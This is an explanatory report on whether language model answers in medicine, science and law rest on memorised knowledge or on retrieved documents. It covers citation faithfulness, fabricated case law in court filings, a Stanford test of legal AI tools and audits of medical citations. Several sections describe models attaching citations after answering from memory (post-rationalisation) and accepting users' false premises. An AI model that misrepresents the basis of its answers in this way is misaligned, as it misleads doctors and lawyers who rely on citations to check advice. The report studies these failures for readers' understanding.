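# Whether language model answers rest on memorised knowledge or retrieved evidence in medicine, science and law

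## Memory, retrieval and citation in a language model's answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. Its answer to a factual question can draw on parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what the model can state from its trained weights without a document in its input. It can also draw on retrieved evidence, which consists of passages that a search step fetched for the question and placed in the model's input. A claim's provenance is which of these two sources its content came from, and a reader usually cannot tell this from the text.

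In its 2024 guideline, the European Association of Urology recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. The association dropped the drug from the 2025 edition after the withdrawal of its US approval for this cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this case among the clinical errors that stale knowledge can cause. A model that tells a doctor "sacituzumab govitecan may be considered" could have produced the same words from weights trained on text from 2024 or from the 2024 guideline itself, retrieved just before answering.

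A doctor can check a retrieved guideline more easily than a sentence the model produces from memory. The guideline has a year on it, so a doctor who sees "2024" can look for a newer edition. It also states which patients the advice covers, and the doctor can open the page to check. A sentence from memory comes with none of this. Dates and patient groups matter because guidelines change both their advice and the patients it applies to. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions of individual recommendations from 275 series of guidelines, including new dose schedules, new thresholds, and wider or narrower groups of eligible patients.

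### How facts get into the weights

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. No separate step stores individual facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. The facts built up through many small updates, and each gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Models also recalled a fact better when the training text had phrased it in several ways. Forgetting continues throughout training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it was still gaining some facts and losing others late in the run.

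The resulting memory is uneven. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an explanation. A model has far fewer internal dimensions than there are facts to hold, so it represents facts in overlapping directions, and recalling one fact picks up interference from the others. A fact comes back when its signal, which grows with its frequency in the training text, exceeds a noise floor of roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. From this they arrive at a formula for the quality of recall:

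quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its share of the training text), σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to data. Model size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation in how accurately 16 models recalled references on 24 topics. The fit is consistent with the interference explanation but does not prove it, as the researchers acknowledge.

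Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a finite model must compress what it learns, and that arbitrary details, such as specific dates, numerical constants and attributes of rare entities, are the hardest to compress. Drug doses and case numbers are details of this kind. The paper's proof shows that some errors must exist but does not establish how many a given model will make.

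When larger models get a fact wrong, the cause may more often be failure to recall it than failure to store it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article text up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could then supply 95–98% of the facts. Without a reasoning step first, however, the same models could not recall 25–33% of them when the questions came in varied wordings and directions. For example, a model may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. For rare facts, recall was much worse than storage. Developers are likely to train heavily on Wikipedia, so the storage figures are probably lower for specialist material. A closed-book test, in which the model answers with no documents supplied, can therefore show that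 a fact is in memory, but a failed test does not show that it is absent.

Training also adjusts the same weights on text from 2018 and text from 2024, and nothing in the procedure ties a memorised fact to a year. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a medical society had changed its advice, with both the new and old advice among the options. Answering closed-book, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15%. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, perhaps because older guidelines have had longer for other authors to cite them. The end date of the training data therefore can't be the whole problem, since it would cause a sudden drop at that date. When a question asked for the advice of a named earlier year, the models' accuracy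 was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current advice. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may score better.

Standard pretraining does not teach a model to cite the documents it learned from (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, 2024). To add this ability, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, first appended each document's title to its text during further training. The model learned to give the title after verbatim quotations but rarely after paraphrased facts. They then generated extra training questions that linked titles to facts in both directions, which raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points.

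Tracing where a model stores a fact, or which training text it came from, is no easier. Augenstein's group could remove most of the neurons in the layers they examined without changing the predictions much, so the knowledge had no obvious location (*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, 2025). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that the training examples with the most influence on a prediction are not always the ones that contain the fact.

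### From question to passages to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the documents that memory lacks. A RAG system searches a collection, gives the passages it finds to a model, and has the model answer from them. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose system used Wikipedia as its collection. The steps are these:

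1. **Indexing.** Before any question arrives, the system cuts the collection into passages (21 million chunks of 100 words for Lewis and colleagues) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content.
2. **Query and search.** It turns the user's question into a vector as well and looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. Some systems match keywords instead.
3. **Ranking.** It keeps the best few. Many systems re-order the first results before choosing: Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, fetched 30 passages by keyword, re-ranked them with a separate model and passed on the top five.
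4. **Input.** It pastes those passages into the model's input together with the question.
5. **Generation.** The model writes the answer token by token.
6. **Citation markers.** In systems that cite, the passages carry numbers, and the answer carries the matching numbers in brackets.

The generation step is where the two sources mix. For a question x and a passage z, the model computes the probability of an answer y as a product over its tokens:

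p(y | x, z) = ∏ᵢ p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which Lewis and colleagues call the "parametric memory". With several passages, their system computed this product for each one and averaged the results, counting passages more heavily if the search had scored them highly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the simpler form, in which all the passages go into one input ahead of the question. Both formulas include θ because retrieval adds a source of information to the input without changing the weights, so the model can still draw on its parametric memory.

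The 2020 system already drew on both memory and retrieved passages. On a set of real search questions, it answered 11.8% correctly even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of these answers, so the figure is not a pure measure of memory. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one particular passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its dependence on any particular passage faded after the first word of the title. Lewis and colleagues then gave the fragment "The Sun" to a version of the generator with no retrieval, and it completed the title from memory.

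Retrieved passages can still override what a model has memorised. Lewis and colleagues asked a system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It got about 70% right when it used Wikipedia from the matching year, but 12% or less when it used the wrong year's. Its generator had only 400 million parameters, so it could memorise little by later standards, and the results for newer models are more mixed. Augenstein's group found that passages shifted models' answers less for facts that change over time than for facts that never change, which is a concern for guidelines because they are revised. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools, one toolkit raised its accuracy on current advice by 5.6 percentage points and another lowered it by 3.15. In one failure they describe, the input included the right guideline alongside other web pages that may have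 conflicted with it.

Models make errors even when they are given the new text directly. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. In a smaller model studied more closely, the errors included the wrong patient group, missing qualifiers and old advice left standing. Because the prompt also contained the old recommendation, the answer alone does not show whether the leftover advice came from the prompt or from memory.

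### Three points at which a system can attach a citation

Some systems add citations after the model has finished its answer, using a separate search for documents that support each sentence. The model may have answered closed-book or with passages in its input. Wallat and colleagues describe both variants and judge both unfaithful "by design", because the later search has no connection with how the model produced the answer. The search can return a document that was never in the model's input.

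Other systems also add citations after the answer is finished, but they choose from the passages already in the input, so the cited passage was at least available to the model. They usually choose by resemblance, or with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Neither method tests whether the passage caused the model to write the sentence. A sentence written from memory will match a good passage just as well as a sentence copied from it, so a citation chosen this way is faithful only by chance. The method in *ContextCite* (2024) relies less on chance because it measures influence, masking parts of the input and estimating how much each one contributed to the response.

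The remaining option is to have the model write its citation markers inline, as part of the answer. The same process then produces both claim and marker with the passages present, so the marker can be faithful. Wallat and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this. The marker is also generated text, and a model can put a plausible number in brackets after a fact it took from memory. The distinction between inline citation and citation added afterwards is also blurred, since Command R+, the model they tested, drafts an answer without citations and then writes a second version with them.

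### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation of a document for a statement:

- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

Most evaluations test only the second condition, which is called citation correctness or support. Citation faithfulness requires all three. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers Berlin, and cites documents 1 and 2. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises the city's night-life.

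The citation of document 1 is faithful if the model took its answer from that document. But almost any model can name the capital of Germany without any documents, so it may have answered from memory and then cited document 1 because the text agreed with its answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. That citation would be correct, because document 1 supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the answer did not come from it. The citation of document 2 is post-rationalised and also wrong, because that document's only connection to the claim is the word "Berlin".

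A reader who opens both documents will see that the night-life citation is wrong. But the reader cannot tell whether the citation of document 1 is faithful or post-rationalised, because the output is the same in both cases. That requires an experiment on the model, and Wallat and colleagues ran one by planting a few words in other documents. Their scheme also allows for the reverse failure, in which a passage shaped the answer but does not contain the claim.

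*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction under different names. An attribution is corroborative if the source supports the claim, regardless of which model wrote it. A contributive attribution identifies a source that helped produce the claim, so it depends on the particular model. For training documents, the paper defines contribution counterfactually, by whether the content of the claim would change if the model were retrained without the document. For example, if a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres and the retrained model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the missing document contributed to the claim. It did not contribute if the retrained model answers "3,475,000 metres", because the content is unchanged.

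*ContextCite* applies the contributive idea to passages in the input and argues that this helps trace errors. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, but a search for causes leads to the passage it misread. For Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation must be both corroborative and contributive.

It is hard to measure how much a retrieved passage contributed to an answer when the model's memory agrees with the passage. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a page of software documentation that correctly says a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model may have learned the same fact in training. If so, removing the page leaves the answer unchanged, and a method based on removal scores the page near zero, as it would an irrelevant page. The same problem arises with the doctor's question whenever the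 model trained on the guideline that the search retrieved. Altering the passage is more informative than deleting it. If the guideline were changed to recommend a different drug and the answer still named sacituzumab govitecan, the name did not come from the guideline.

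## Invented court cases and the legal research tools meant to prevent them

A statement of law needs a source that other people can find and read. Courts decide disputes by applying the statutes in force and precedents, which are earlier decisions that bind or guide later courts. A sentence such as "the deadline is 60 days" therefore carries weight only if a statute, rule or decision supports it. Opposing lawyers must be able to read that authority to answer the argument, because it may concern a different kind of deadline or a higher court may have since overruled it. Even a true statement of law from a model's memory is of little use in a brief (the written argument a party files) until someone has found an authority for it.

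A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whichever tool produced the text. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law supports the arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. A judge can sanction a breach, for example with a fine. The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI (GAI) in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to the opinion, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task".

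### From *Mata v. Avianca* to more than 2,300 decisions

Most public chatbots do not search a legal database when a user asks for case law, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). They answer from memory. A case citation consists of names, a volume number, a page and a year, the kind of arbitrary details that Mohsin and colleagues expect a model to compress badly. But the format is the same in millions of documents, so a model can produce a well-formed citation to a case that does not exist.

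The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty. The court found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding learning the truth and then making misleading statements about it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. In December 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In October, Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

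The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. But courts can take months to rule on a bad filing, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise.

Charlotin also told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the documented rate at about one for every 41,000 US cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher because the count includes only errors that someone caught.

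Sanctions vary widely. In Vaquill's count of US entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, though these figures mix penalties with awards of legal fees. Two federal appeals courts explained in 2026 what had moved them:

- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.
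- In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June), the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. It too wrote that an early admission of AI use might have reduced the sanction.

Language models sometimes invent evidence as well as law. In an appeal against a murder conviction, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer for filing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

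### The Stanford test

Companies that sell legal research tools offered retrieval as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on three products and compared them with GPT-4. All four systems date from 2024 and their makers have since released newer ones, so the error rates do not describe the tools lawyers buy today. The study still shows in detail how a system with access to the right documents can get the law wrong.

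The products differed in what they could search:

- **Lexis+ AI** searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes, regulations and treatises.
- **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** searched Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, and appears to have used GPT-4 to write its answers.
- **Ask Practical Law AI**, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only a collection of practical guides by the company's own lawyers.

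GPT-4 answered closed-book, with an instruction to cite case law and not to hedge.

The team compiled 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them (with one exception). This prevented the team from choosing questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. It copied 40 questions word for word from existing legal question sets and wrote or adapted the other 162. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation material. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, re-marked 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

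Magesh and colleagues graded answers on correctness and groundedness. An answer is *correct* if it is true and relevant. A correct answer is *grounded* if it cites valid and applicable authorities for its main claims, *misgrounded* if the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply, and *ungrounded* if it cites nothing. In the paper's example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and it is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so their definition covers much more than invented cases.

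Groundedness in this sense is a stricter form of support, because a cited passage can match the claim and still fail if the decision was later overruled or came from the wrong state. Groundedness does not test faithfulness, since the *Obergefell* citation would pass even if the model had answered from memory and added the citation afterwards.

| Tool (2024 version) | Correct and grounded | Refused or ungrounded | Hallucinated |
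|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to TrustCitation's notes on the study. All three products therefore did better than a general model working from memory, but partly because they declined to answer some questions. Among answers that were neither refused nor ungrounded, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 44% from Westlaw and roughly 46% from Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues found that the two Thomson Reuters tools, when they did respond, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

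Westlaw's result is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement was enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated. This is a fair way to count from a lawyer's point of view, since every extra statement also takes time to check.

### How the tools got the law wrong

Westlaw's tool was asked about a borrower who obtains a loan by fraud. It answered that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, and that the Supreme Court established this in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real, but the Court held the opposite. It ruled that the property in question is the money the banks lost, not the collateral. A lawyer who looked the case up by name would find it, but would have to read the decision to discover the mistake.

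Lexis+ AI made a different error in an answer about car searches. It stated that police may make a limited search for identity documents when a driver cannot produce them. That rule comes from a California case, *Arturo D.*, but Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A court that rejects a rule usually describes it first, so a passage taken from the decision can look like support for the rule. Lexis+ AI also presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, citing the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down.

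Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts the best-known error. Researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the false premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. The researchers ran this example before they fixed the question set, so it does not count towards the published rates. It was also not typical. In the main test, the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind, and agreement with a mistaken user contributed to no more than 6% of any product's hallucinations.

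Other causes mattered much more, and they differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often after the search had found relevant material. One Westlaw answer said a court had recognised players' rights in the digital content they made in the game *Second Life*. According to the cited passage, the company behind the game had announced this policy, so a better search engine would not have prevented the mistake.

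It is harder to tell whether a false statement came from memory. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question about abortion law by stating that courts apply the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal, and one has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The answer matches decades of older legal writing better than it matches these articles. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data over the retrieved text when its training data contains far more writing in favour of one rule. That would explain this answer, but the products do not reveal exactly which passages the model received, so it may instead have misread them.

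A Westlaw answer shows the reverse problem, in which a source seems to have shaped the text but was not cited. The answer included an exception to a rule about which issues certain courts may decide together. The same wording appeared in a Missouri decision listed in the search results below the answer, but Missouri's Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point. The researchers suspect that Westlaw wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case its own system flagged as bad law. If so, the filter left the false claim in place but removed the citation, along with the flag a lawyer would have seen with it.

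### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. It compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, and Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext, a legal technology news site, criticised the study for comparing two different kinds of product. It also pointed out that Dahn's "nearly to zero" remark was about the Westlaw product. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked that product the Ginsburg question and got the right answer.

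The objection was fair, since Practical Law could not search the decisions that many of the questions required. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran their questions on the tool in late May. Westlaw gave more accurate answers than Practical Law but also hallucinated about twice as often.

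Thomson Reuters then disputed the new figure. Its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately asked hard questions and customers may well ask easier ones. The Stanford researchers say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. But Thomson Reuters kept its test data private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the grading.

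LexisNexis also reported a lower rate from its own analysis. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly and that an upgrade in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. He maintained that the company's promise concerned *linked* citations, where the user can click through to a real document. Magesh and colleagues answer that, by that standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question and still be "hallucination-free". LexisNexis nonetheless promoted the study's comparison with its competitor, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*.

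The dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means. In the interview behind the "nearly to zero" quotation, Dahn went on to discuss made-up case names and statutes, and the study's examples suggest that retrieval does make those rarer. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed using "errors" instead, since many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The narrower meaning makes the advertising easier to defend, but it doesn't help a lawyer who relies on a false account of a real case.

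The researchers' wider complaint was that nobody outside the companies could check the products. One of them told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that companies claiming a system does not hallucinate have a responsibility to provide evidence. The newer tools have the same problem. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the researchers' study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August.

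### Real cases, false descriptions

In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading legal arguments in briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The authorities in the briefs were real, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer, who had left the checking to staff. It added that the risk of error remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology company. Neither this one case nor the database provides an error rate. In Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers.

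*Farris* fits a change that judges have noticed. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the "problem now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Charlotin's database records fabricated and misrepresented case law separately. A single filing can contain both, as in a UK immigration case from November 2025 with one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones. Retrieval may partly explain the change. A tool that can link only to documents in its collection will rarely cite a case that does not exist, but it can still misrepresent the cases it finds.

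In January 2026, the defendants in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief and filed a correction the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She did not sanction the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

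In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case behind the $110,204.38 total, the lawyers' side deleted the invented cases from the brief but, as in the previous example, left in the claims that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up.

An invented case is quick to detect because a search in a legal database finds nothing. A real case that has been misused passes that search. It also passes a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for showing whether a decision is still good law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. To detect the misuse, the checker has to open the decision, find the relevant passage, and work out whether the words are the court's own ruling or its summary of one side's argument. The checker must then determine whether the decision binds the court in the present case and whether it supports the sentence in the brief. Magesh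 and colleagues consider misused authorities potentially more dangerous than invented ones for this reason.

Court rules are beginning to require lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to one US state's rules under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking accuracy takes longer than checking existence, and if a lawyer has to read every cited decision, a legal research tool saves much less time than its advertising suggests. The law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing firm measurements of its benefit, because the effort of checking the output made the gains hard to measure.

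Software can do part of this reading by comparing each claim with the passage cited for it. But in many of the Stanford errors, a later decision had changed the law, so the cited document contained no sign of the problem.

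## Medical answers checked against the sources they cite

In medicine, as in law, a source lets the reader check whether advice is still current. A doctor also needs the source to judge how good the evidence is and whether it applies to the patient. A large randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, deserves more weight than a few case reports, but a trial in healthy adults may be a poor guide for a child or someone with kidney disease.

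*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, sets out three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether its design, date, population and institutional authority suit the reader's purpose. The usual list of links often shows only whether the source exists. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* reports a test of patient advice on fasting with chronic kidney disease, in which ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored above 4 out of 5 for relevance and balance, but only about 3 for making clear when the information was produced.

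Being able to trace an answer to its source also matters for responsibility. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, and a Dutch doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described its output as something "you have to validate as a doctor". One interviewee used the AI search engine Perplexity because it lists its sources. If the advice is wrong, knowing the source also helps a hospital work out whether the guideline, the search or the model was at fault.

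### The US rule on reviewable advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that the maker needs clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The current guidance on this exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. To escape device regulation, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

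- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision with recommendations;
- it enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the law. For the last condition, it recommends that the software identify its sources, including the date or version of any guideline, and describe its data well enough for a clinician to judge whether the data fit the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information. The agency is worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

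One example in the guidance is a program that ranks approved depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It counts as a device because the user cannot get the full study reports and the program does not identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs is exempt because it identifies the full reports and the closest matches, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomised.

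Post-rationalised citations are a problem for the last condition. A clinician can check the linked guideline and find that it supports the advice, even though the model produced the advice from memory. The model might also answer the next question from memory, on a point where the guideline has changed.

### How SourceCheckup measures support

SourceCheckup is an automated audit of whether the sources in medical answers support what the answers state. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Daniel Ho, who worked on the Stanford test of legal research tools, is also an author of this study. The team had described the method a year earlier in a preprint with five models and 1,200 questions, *How well do LLMs cite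 relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024):

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page. The page is a Mayo Clinic fact page for patients, an UpToDate article for doctors, or a post from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs.
2. The model being tested answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence that gives the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women becomes two statements.
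4. The program downloads the cited pages, and GPT-4 judges whether each page contains evidence for each statement. Three statements and two pages make six pairs.

A statement counts as supported if at least one of the cited pages supports it, and an answer is fully supported if all its statements are. This test is lenient because it doesn't penalise links that are irrelevant or placed next to the wrong sentence. Some RAG systems split answers into statements in a similar way to correct them before the user sees them.

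To check GPT-4's judgments, the team had three doctors assess 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view on 88% of them, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85% on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 cases in which GPT-4 had found no support for a statement from the search-enabled model, and they agreed with GPT-4 in 105. An overly strict judge is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates of unsupported statements.

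In the published study, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

The preprint helps explain figures like these, because its search-enabled GPT-4 had almost the same results, with 31% of statements unsupported and 46% of answers not fully supported. Its answers contained about six statements each, so if the unsupported ones had been spread at random, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported. The unsupported statements must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers. One reason is that more than 20% of the answers listed no sources, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they would account for roughly two-thirds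 of the unsupported statements. A missing citation is less dangerous than a misleading one, because the reader can see that there is nothing to check.

Support also varied with the type of question. The sources cited by search-enabled GPT-4 fully supported close to 80% of its answers to Mayo Clinic questions but only around 30% of its answers to Reddit questions. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources. They are also closer to what patients ask than questions written from a fact page are.

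### Unsupported statements that are true

SourceCheckup measures whether a cited source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Wu and colleagues chose to measure support because medical experts may disagree about what is true, while a reader can open the source and judge whether it backs the statement.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes two of the failures. In one, GPT-4 with search generated the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited contained the opposite conclusion. In the other, its answer gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type in which the current flows in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, in which the current flows in both directions.

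The gambling statement conflicts with its source. The defibrillator dose could still be correct, but even then it did not come from the cited page. It may have come from another page that the model retrieved and did not cite, though it is at least as likely to have come from training text about defibrillators. Wu and colleagues suggest that models add to what they retrieve, either from knowledge gained in pretraining or by inventing the addition.

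### Following the evidence through a medical RAG system

SourceCheckup examines only the finished answer and its links, so it cannot show where a system went wrong. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage, producing 80,502 judgements. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 real patient questions and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both with and without retrieval.

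Each question came with a reference answer, which the researchers divided into statements. They labelled 1,925 of these "must-have", meaning a correct answer needs them. For each question, the search fetched 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and a medical education site.

The experts compared every must-have statement with all 16 passages retrieved for its question, which took 30,800 judgements. Only 22% of the passages supported any must-have statement, even partly, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the passages covered 33% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions, whose long case histories may have made relevant passages harder to find.

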